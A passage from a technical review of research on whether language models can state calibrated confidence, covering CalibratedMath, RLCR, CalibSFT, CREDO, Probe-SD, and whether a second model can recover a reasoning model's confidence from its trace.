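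The researchers' choice of when to stop training shows the same problem. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 gets one right. Confidences of 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would be perfect, but the labels train the model to say 50% for both. After about 2,700 examples, the model's confidence was still getting closer to the labels but was no longer getting better at predicting whether individual answers were right, so the researchers stopped there. The final model may therefore have used some information about particular answers. The researchers did not report whether its confidence separated right from wrong answers within a sub-task, which would have tested this directly.

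The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that GPT-3 expressed its own uncertainty. The training labels came from GPT-3's performance, not from human confidence. But, as with P(IK), the training target was a success rate, and where that rate differed from GPT-3's credence, training did not favor stating the credence.

### Results on CalibratedMath

The mean squared error (MSE) below is the Brier score multiplied by 100. The calibration error is similar to expected calibration error (ECE), with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The constant baseline gives every answer the single probability that scored best on the training set.

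| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multiply-divide MSE | Multi-answer calibration error | Multiply-divide calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised numbers | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Verbalised words | 29.0 | 12.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, verbalised numbers were clearly the best, although the model was still underconfident. On Multiply-divide, they did no better than the constant and worse than both logits. The model seemed to write only numbers it had seen as labels, which may be part of the difficulty.

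The choice of training set mattered too. When the researchers trained on Multiply-divide instead, the MSE of verbalised numbers on Multi-answer rose to 36.3, barely better than the untrained answer logit's 37.4. Labels above 50% were rare in that training set, but most Multi-answer questions required them.

### Did GPT-3 consult its own uncertainty?

One less interesting explanation that Lin and colleagues considered for their results was that GPT-3 had learned to write out information already in its answer logit. They argued against this by pointing out that verbalised probability did much better than the answer logit on Multi-answer. That is weak evidence, because a rescaled copy of the logit could also have a lower error. They also found that the two methods' scores were only modestly correlated across Multiply-divide sub-tasks. This is more persuasive, though it compares the methods'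 errors and not their confidence in individual answers.

The other explanation was that GPT-3 had learned simple cues to difficulty, such as large numbers. To test it, they trained a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operator and the number format, with the same labels. Its MSE was 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, compared with 29.0 and 12.7 for verbalised probability. According to an appendix, the verbalised probability figures differ from the headline figures of 22.0 and 15.5 because the headline figures are for confidence stated as numbers, while the comparison used confidence stated in words.

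Both versions beat the regression on both test sets, but on Multi-answer the margin was only 0.7 for words, compared with 7.7 for numbers. The regression was also a fairly weak baseline because it could not have learned anything about operators missing from the training set. The test makes the crudest cues an unlikely explanation, but GPT-3 may still have learned to recognise hard questions in subtler ways.

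The researchers argued that GPT-3 already had the relevant information before fine-tuning. They used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning to turn each question and answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. They then trained a linear probe to predict correctness from these embeddings. Its MSE was 31.2 on Multi-answer and 14.0 on Multiply-divide, where it did better than verbalised numbers. The embeddings therefore contained information about correctness, but information about the difficulty of the question could have produced the same result.

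They also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, by putting labelled examples in the prompt and choosing a new random set for each question. For this test, they averaged the model's five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability, instead of using only the top one. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and with 50 it was almost as good as after fine-tuning. Fifty examples cannot cover many combinations of task and difficulty, so GPT-3 probably used information it had already learned. The test doesn't show whether that information was about the answer or the type of question.

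Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any internal state. They think a model calibrated on diverse questions is unlikely to be only imitating a calibrated person, which would be a form of dishonesty. Their argument is weaker against the possibility that GPT-3 learned which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. It would then pass the same tests without any deception and without using its confidence in the particular answer.

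### Confidence on request

Current chat models will state a confidence whenever asked, without special training, but the number is often far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, in the models it covers, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence computed from token probabilities on the same questions. For one small model, Gemma-3-4B, the expected calibration error was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for stated confidence.

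Stronger models tend to do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

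Newer models vary in the same way. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the person who wrote a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but stated an average confidence of 43%. The Claude models instead understated their confidence, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers.

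### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Lin and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as a more principled alternative to their labels. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this idea to models that reason before answering. Standard training for such models gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence $q$:

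$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with 100% confidence earns 1. A wrong answer earns −1 with 100% confidence and 0 with 0% confidence.

This might seem to reward a model for giving an obviously wrong answer and admitting it. But if an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

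For any given answer, the best report is $q = p$, which earns an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone doesn't create this incentive, because a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The combined reward also fails to create it if the penalty is logarithmic. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would then have an expected reward of $0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would get 0.

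Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions so the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. They also tested it on six other datasets.

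| Confidence estimate | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks AUROC | Other tasks ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer's token probability, same model | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, same model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
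| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it reduced expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. After correctness-only training, the model's stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance, even though the same model's token probabilities separated them well.

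The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the correctness-only model for such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

The RLCR model's stated confidences were still somewhat incoherent. When it gave different answers to the same question on different runs, its confidences in them should have added up to at most 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks, although by less than after correctness-only training.

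A proper scoring rule is also a classic way to elicit a forecaster's actual credence, but this assumes that the forecaster has fixed beliefs and is trying to score well. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making reports that earned high rewards more likely. The earlier model, which holds a credence of 0.95 in every answer but is right 70% of the time, earns an expected 0.43 for writing "95%" and 0.49 for writing "70%", so training favours "70%". The reward is the same whether the model's credence also falls to 0.70 or the model simply learns to write a different number.

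### When the model keeps writing the same few numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three small open-weight models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%. Even wrong answers mostly had one of a few high confidence levels.

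They showed mathematically why this is hard to undo. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If a model writes "40%" once in a thousand responses, training pushes it towards "40%" by at most a thousandth of the difference in reward, even when 40% is exactly right. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

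Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. They then chose equal numbers of responses for each target, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1.

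With this preparation, the ECE of RLCR fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight non-mathematical tests. ECE also fell for all four other reinforcement learning methods tested. Supervised fine-tuning alone transferred less well. On the non-mathematical tests, it reduced ECE but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less overconfident but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

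*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of training to the reasoning trace by using the confidence a model states while reasoning as well as the confidence it states with its answer.

### Reading two tokens instead of a number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that sampling the confidence as text is part of the problem. A sampled number varies at random from run to run. It is also a discrete choice, so training can reward or penalise it but cannot adjust it directly the way it could adjust a continuous quantity.

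The CREDO method adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model gives its answer, analyses its uncertainty, and then reaches a position reserved for one of these tokens. The confidence $c$ is the high token's share of the two tokens' combined probability, the same calculation as for P(True). Training directly reduces the squared difference between $c$ and a target, while ordinary reinforcement learning improves the answers. CREDO also gives more weight to responses where the confidence and the outcome disagree, such as confident mistakes.

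On seven mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B, CREDO had higher accuracy than RLCR (75.2% against 68.2%), a lower ECE (0.103 against 0.159) and a higher AUROC (0.933 against 0.831). On programming tests, CREDO's ECE was 0.064 and RLCR's was 0.075. The difference in ECE was larger when Fan and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on programming (0.138 against 0.228).

Two of their comparisons suggest that a model trained only on correctness already has much of the information it needs to state its confidence. In the first, they replaced the number such a model sampled with an average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without any retraining, though ECE hardly changed. The average kept distinctions in the model's distribution over numbers that a single sampled number lost. In the second, they added a separate output layer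 to a correctness-only model and trained it to predict whether each answer was right. In a single run on mathematics, its ECE was 0.106, close to CREDO's 0.094.

CREDO's target also makes its number hard to interpret as a credence. The target is half the answer's own correctness and half the average correctness of the eight responses sampled for that question. Fan and colleagues show that the ideal output is then

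$$c^* = 0.5625\,\mu + 0.4375\,p$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that this particular answer is right, given everything the model has written, and $p$ is the model's overall success rate on the question. If the reasoning in one response makes its answer 90% likely to be right, but the model usually succeeds only 30% of the time, the ideal output is about 64%. Mixing in the success rate makes the target less noisy, but the output is then a compromise between two predictions of success.

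Like the indirect logit of 2022, CREDO's confidence score is a trained token probability, so it has the same practical drawback. A reader who sees only the text gets "high" or "low", and needs access to token probabilities for the full number.

### Putting an internal signal into words

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a way to keep the confidence in the text. They cite findings by Kumaran that a stated number predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than whether the answer is right. They therefore took their training numbers from the model's activations instead. Their method, Probe-SD, works as follows:

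1. Train a linear probe on TriviaQA questions to predict from the model's activations, just after it finishes reasoning and before it answers, whether the answer will be right.
2. Sample 20 responses to each training question and compute the probe's score for each.
3. Replace the confidence that the model stated, both in the reasoning and after the answer, with the probe's score.
4. Use a judge model to discard responses whose wording no longer fits the new number.
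5. Fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and put its confidence at around 85%. The probe's score was 66%, so the edited response gave 66% in both places, with the reasoning otherwise unchanged.

Probe-SD reduced Qwen3-14B's ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions. When Xi and colleagues labelled every response to a question with the question's average probe score, ECE on those three sets fell further, to 0.099. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, ECE on the three sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140, or to 0.089 with the averaged label. The probe was much better at recognising which questions the model could answer than which of its answers to a question was right, which may explain why averaging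 did no harm.

They also tried a label close to the one from 2022, using the model's success rate on each question instead of on a whole sub-task. This gave an ECE of 0.227 on the three other sets, twice that of Probe-SD, even though the success rates estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did. The probe's advantage came mainly from how it ranked the responses. A hybrid label that kept the probe's ranking but took its values from the success rates lowered ECE to 0.145.

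Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily than its own success rates because the ranking depends only on information already in the model's activations. Success rates vary partly for reasons that the activations do not reflect, and the model could learn that variation only by memorising it question by question. This is some evidence that a Probe-SD model reports an internal signal and does not merely repeat memorised success rates. But the probe was trained to predict whether answers are correct, so the signal is still a prediction of success.

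Editing the reasoning makes the text more consistent. About 22% of responses stated a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. In those responses, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points 28.0% of the time with ConfTuner, which trains only the final number, and 0.1% of the time with Probe-SD. This agreement is not independent evidence of what the model believes, because Probe-SD's training put the same number in both places.

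On a mathematics test, the probe's scores still ranked answers usefully but were no longer calibrated. Neither the probe nor the trained model detected mistakes that the model made consistently. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all four orders of the options, every confidence estimate stayed between 0.65 and 0.89. This is a failure for someone trying to catch errors, but the estimates may well reflect the model's credence accurately, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may really believe it.

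## Can a second model recover confidence from the reasoning trace?

If a reader model can arrive at the same confidence as the model that wrote the trace, an outsider may not need the writer's report or access to its internals. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind*, using a DeepSeek reasoning model. Their test assumes that a model's stated confidence depends on what it writes while reasoning, and there is good evidence that it does.

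### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with related models that do not write long traces. Each model worked on the question, reviewed how confident it was, and then picked one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). Some reasoning models tended to skip the review, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them do it.

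The reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons (six models on six sets of questions). On factual questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the improvement did not simply come from getting more answers right. The count of 33 is a little uncertain because the published figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical on all six sets, which looks like a copying error.

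In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results with one of the same pairs of models. The pair is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1. Podolak and Verma also used this distilled model. Each cell in the table gives the chat model's number first and the reasoning model's second.

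| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 | Yoon and colleagues |
| NonambigQA (factual questions) | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 | Yoon and colleagues |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.7%, 65.7% | 0.752, 0.240 | 0.695, 0.813 | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.4%, 62.6% | 0.411, 0.217 | 0.603, 0.798 | Zeng and colleagues |
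| FreshQA (factual questions) | 35.2%, 36.3% | 0.438, 0.483 | 0.732, 0.769 | Zeng and colleagues |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5.3%, 7.3% | 0.623, 0.702 | 0.615, 0.611 | Zeng and colleagues |

The two studies disagree about calibration on factual questions, probably in part because the questions differ in difficulty. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model rarely states a confidence below 55%. This does little harm on TriviaQA, where the model is right 73% of the time, but causes a large calibration error on SimpleQA, where the model is right 7% of the time.

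Another part comes from questions the models declined to answer. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on the questions each model attempted, and across SimpleQA and FreshQA the chat model declined 2,492 questions while the reasoning model declined only 76. On the questions that both attempted, the gap in ECE was smaller (0.591 for the chat model and 0.640 for the reasoning model). The AUROC results are more consistent across tests. Reasoning improved the ranking of answers on five of the six tests and made almost no difference on SimpleQA.

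Yoon and colleagues also cut traces off at every tenth of their length to find which part mattered, using forced answering to get an answer and a confidence at each point. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily along the trace, while the other models' did not. In one trace the answer was "Cleisthenes" at every point, but the confidence fell when the model considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him.

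They then edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had it state its confidence again. When they removed the alternatives and the backtracking and kept only the steps that supported the final answer, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Accuracy hardly changed. Removing the explicit review of confidence worsened both measures much less (an ECE of 0.063 and an AUROC of 0.763). The model was a kind of reader here, since it had to judge its confidence from an altered text, and it became overconfident when the text no longer mentioned rival answers.

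The models without reasoning training benefited too. When the prompt included three examples of this exploratory style, GLM-4-32B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Writing out alternatives therefore seems to help even models that weren't trained to do it.

Reasoning can also raise a model's confidence without justification. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, found that models tended to assign a higher probability to their predicted answer the more often the trace mentioned it, even when the answer was wrong. In a small experiment with several rounds of reasoning and answering, the answer's probability rose to nearly 1 after one round, although accuracy did not improve. The paper measured token probabilities, not stated confidences, but a reader of the trace could see the repetition that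 raised the probabilities.

### How much does one trace leave out?

A single trace is one of many the model could have produced. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much more an observer learns from further runs. They ran three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks and compared stated confidence, agreement between runs (sampling consistency), and an equal-weight average of the two. With several runs, they took the most common answer and averaged the confidence stated in the runs that gave it.

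| Signal | Runs | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other science and technical subjects | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

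Two runs with both stated confidence and agreement did better than eight runs with either signal alone. This suggests that a trace doesn't contain everything relevant to whether the answer is right, because if it did, learning that a second run agreed would add little. The effect in mathematics is smaller than the averages suggest, because much of it comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems. On the much larger mathematics section of MMLU-Pro, adding agreement to two stated confidences raised AUROC from 0.811 to 0.855, an improvement similar to those in the other subjects.

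These results show limits on how well a reader of one trace can predict correctness, but they are less informative about credence. A model might be sure of its answer at the end of every run and still reach different answers in different runs, depending on how the reasoning went. One trace could then accurately indicate the model's credence at the end of that run without reliably predicting its answer in the next.

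Agreement has its own weakness in reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off and measured how often wrong answers to the same question coincided. If $n$ of the sampled answers to a question are wrong and $n_a$ of those give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

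$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two are each different, $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With reasoning, the models were wrong less often, but they repeated the same mistake more when they were wrong, so agreement became a weaker sign that an answer was right.

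### The reader experiment

Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure based on repeated sampling:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" count as one answer.
3. Work out the share $p_k$ of answers that fall in each group $k$.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

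Entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread out. It is 0.20 for a split of 95 to 5, and 1.08 for the split of 40, 35 and 25 in the earlier example about *Fight Club*.

When the distilled DeepSeek model gave an answer and then immediately stated its confidence, it was often overconfident, and semantic entropy was the more reliable signal. Podolak and Verma suspected that this was because semantic entropy used far more computation. Repeated sampling explores the range of answers the model might give. A model that answers at once doesn't explore these alternatives, but a long trace might let it do so within a single run.

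In a test on 270 questions, the model had to reason for a set number of tokens before it answered. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. The AUROC also rose on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues had less success with longer traces. When they added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to make the models continue, calibration did not reliably improve. Podolak and Verma, however, started with almost no reasoning, so most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred tokens.

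Podolak and Verma gave the DeepSeek model's traces to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no other input. They converted its reading of each trace into an entropy score, which is low when the trace points to one answer and high when several remain possible. With traces of 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's own stated confidence. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57. Podolak and Verma took this as a sign that the stated confidence might be merely a statistic of the alternatives that came up during the reasoning.

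### From a trace to a probability

A second model would have to infer confidence from traces like one in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), in which Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States. The model wrote that Toyota sold its first car there in 1958 and opened its first dealership the same year. It added that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, but that 1958 was the commonly accepted answer. It answered 1958, while the answer key has 1957.

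Suppose a reader has no knowledge of Toyota's history. It sees two candidates, two pieces of support for 1958, one doubt, and a conclusion in favour of 1958. If it judges that the trace supports 1958 over 1957 by 4 to 1, it gives 1958 a probability of 0.8 and 1957 a probability of 0.2. The entropy is

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

The number 4 is a judgement, and another reader might say 3 or 10. One could get the number by asking the reader for a percentage, by checking the token probabilities it gives to "1958" and "1957", or by sampling its guess many times.

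Now suppose the reader already thinks that 1957 is nine times as likely as 1958. If it treats the trace as evidence about the truth and combines that evidence with its own opinion by Bayes' rule, the odds for 1958 become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{4}{1} = \frac{4}{9}$$

and the probability is 4/13, or about 0.31. This is a better estimate of whether the answer is right, but a worse estimate of what Qwen3-8B believes. The reader's output has mixed the two models' opinions together.

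In this idealised case, one could separate the reader's prior belief from the trace's contribution by giving the reader the question without the trace. It would then assign 1958 a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the reader's odds with the trace, 4 to 9, by these prior odds recovers the 4 to 1 that came from the trace. Real readers may not combine their prior beliefs with the trace so exactly.

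An entropy score does not depend on which answer the reader rates most likely. A reader that ignored the trace and gave 1957 a probability of 0.9 would have an entropy of 0.33, lower than the 0.50 of the reader that accepted the trace. It would therefore count as more confident, even though it rated the model's answer as probably wrong.

### What the match in AUROC establishes

The reader and the DeepSeek model were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. With 270 questions, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The two may still have given different scores to the same questions and made mistakes on different ones.

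The correlation of 0.57 is the more direct evidence, and it is modest. If this is Spearman's, the usual rank correlation, a straight-line fit to one ranking accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57 squared). The rest could reflect noise in either score or something in the model's confidence that the reader missed.

Some correlation would also appear even if the scores had nothing in common except that both were higher for right answers. Suppose half the answers are right, both scores follow bell curves of equal spread for right and wrong answers, and the average scores for right and wrong answers differ by $d$ standard deviations. If the scores are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is

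$$r = \frac{(d/2)^2}{1 + (d/2)^2}$$

An AUROC of about 0.85 corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.44, which makes $r$ about 0.34. The observed 0.57 is clearly higher, so the reader and the model probably shared something beyond the ability to spot errors. That could be the balance of alternatives in the trace, as Podolak and Verma suggest, or just similar estimates of which questions are hard.

Del and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They tested models that gave a confidence along with their answers, and also had a reasoning model read the finished trace in a second pass and give a confidence. When prompted to check the reasoning steps, the second pass had an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in science and 0.715 in humanities. Simply asking the answering model for its confidence gave 0.732, 0.772 and 0.700. It therefore seems fairly common for a reader to do about as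 well as the model itself. However, the second pass could have worked out many of the answers independently, so these scores don't show what information it got from the trace.

The text of the trace may not contain all the information about the model's confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that, in one reasoning model, simple probes could recover confidence information from activations along the trace, most strongly at its last token. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that models are sometimes confident of their final answer long before the text shows it.

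### Controls for the reader's own knowledge

Four controls would help to show what a reader is using.

| Control | What it removes | Expected result if the reader relies on the alternatives in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer without the trace | The trace | The reader does much worse |
| Trace with the final answer removed | The model's stated conclusion | The reader does nearly as well |
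| Trace from another question | The link between the trace and the answer | The reader does no better than chance |
| Reader that cannot solve the task | The reader's own knowledge of the answer | The reader does nearly as well |

Tu and colleagues had ten judge models decide whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, both with the reasoning trace and, as a control, without it. Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

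| Judge | Verdicts matching the answer key, without trace | With trace | Answers accepted, without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Seeing the trace led the weak judge to accept wrong answers and helped two of the strong judges find mistakes. It did not change the accuracy of GPT-4o, the larger relative of Podolak and Verma's reader. This is a reason to doubt that their reader succeeded because of the trace, but the comparison is imperfect because Tu and colleagues asked for a yes or no verdict, showed the judges the question, and used shorter, unforced reasoning.

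One result from the same experiment favours Podolak and Verma. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers immediately after writing them, it accepted 61.4%. As an outside judge, it accepted 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without it. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, accepted 62.6% of the same answers when it could see the trace. Both readers of the trace therefore accepted answers at close to the rate Qwen3-8B had when judging itself. Similar rates could still hide disagreement about individual answers, and one of the two readers was Qwen3-8B itself, which had the same knowledge and mistakes as the model it was judging.

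A trace often states its conclusion before it ends, so a reader could copy the conclusion and report high confidence. One control is to remove the answer from the trace. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) had judges assess reasoning on multiple-choice questions after a program deleted the final answer letter, though any earlier statement of the answer remained. The judges also saw each question and worked through it themselves first, so they could still rely on their own knowledge.

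Cutting off the end of the trace is cruder but may work better. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence signal in a reasoning model saturates once the model has put its answer into words. The experimenters therefore cut Gemini Flash 3's traces at 90% of their length and made it answer from there. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from its accuracy after a full trace, but its probabilities were no longer all at the extremes. A reader given the same 90% would have to judge the balance of the argument. It would be estimating the model's credence at that point, which could change in the last tenth.

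The closest test to giving a reader another question's trace is the one in which hints from a different problem lowered P(IK), but that was a model's prediction about itself, not a reader's estimate. A swapped trace would also look odd next to the original question, and readers react strongly to oddness. Tu and colleagues put four true facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of each trace. The facts had no bearing on whether the answer was right or on what the answering model believed, yet the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. With the facts at the end, it fell only to 39.2%.

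A second model could also use a trace's length without understanding its content. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that length alone signals uncertainty about as well as stated confidence does, and Althoubi gives the AUROC for length in that paper as 0.62 to 0.79. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for right answers across all four tests. Zeng and colleagues found that models also state lower confidence after longer traces. Estimates based only on length would therefore correlate with both correctness and the first model's stated confidence.

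Podolak and Verma's design partly controls for trace length, because their forced budgets gave the traces similar lengths. In ordinary use, trace length varies freely, so swapping in a different trace of the same length would be a useful check. *U-Space* lengthened traces without adding information that should affect the model's certainty, and some uncertainty scores still changed.

One way to keep a reader model from solving the task itself is to hide the question. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to read traces from multiple-choice tests. The reader knew which letters were valid but saw neither the question nor the correct answer. It had to name the letter that the trace supported, or "N" if the trace supported none. The aim was to identify the trace's conclusion, whether or not it was correct. Asking the reader for a probability for each letter would turn this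 into an estimate of confidence. The reader could still recover the question from many traces, because models often begin by restating it, as Qwen3-8B did with Toyota.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a small network whose only input is the model's confidence in each successive token. The network gets no text, so it cannot solve the problem itself. But it also has no information about which alternatives the model considered, and it needs token probabilities that a reader of the text does not have.

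*PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing the best of several traces, uses an evaluator model to calculate the probability of the answer given the question and the trace. Changing the evaluator had little effect on accuracy, and small models could evaluate the traces of larger ones. This suggests that the probability depends mostly on the trace rather than on the evaluator's knowledge. The result may partly reflect how easy the task is, since almost any model can predict an answer that the trace has already stated.

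A second model that knows little may be better at measuring credence than one that knows more. In the tests on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B was a poor judge of correctness because it accepted the claims in the traces. But taking a sincere argument at face value, including its mistakes, is usually the right way to infer what the writer believed.

The question given to the second model also matters. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is a better guide to whether it will stick to its answer than to whether the answer is right, both in reasoning models and in others. The second model's estimate may therefore be closer to the first model's stated confidence if it is asked "Which answer will this model give, and how firmly will it hold to it?" rather than "Is this answer correct?"

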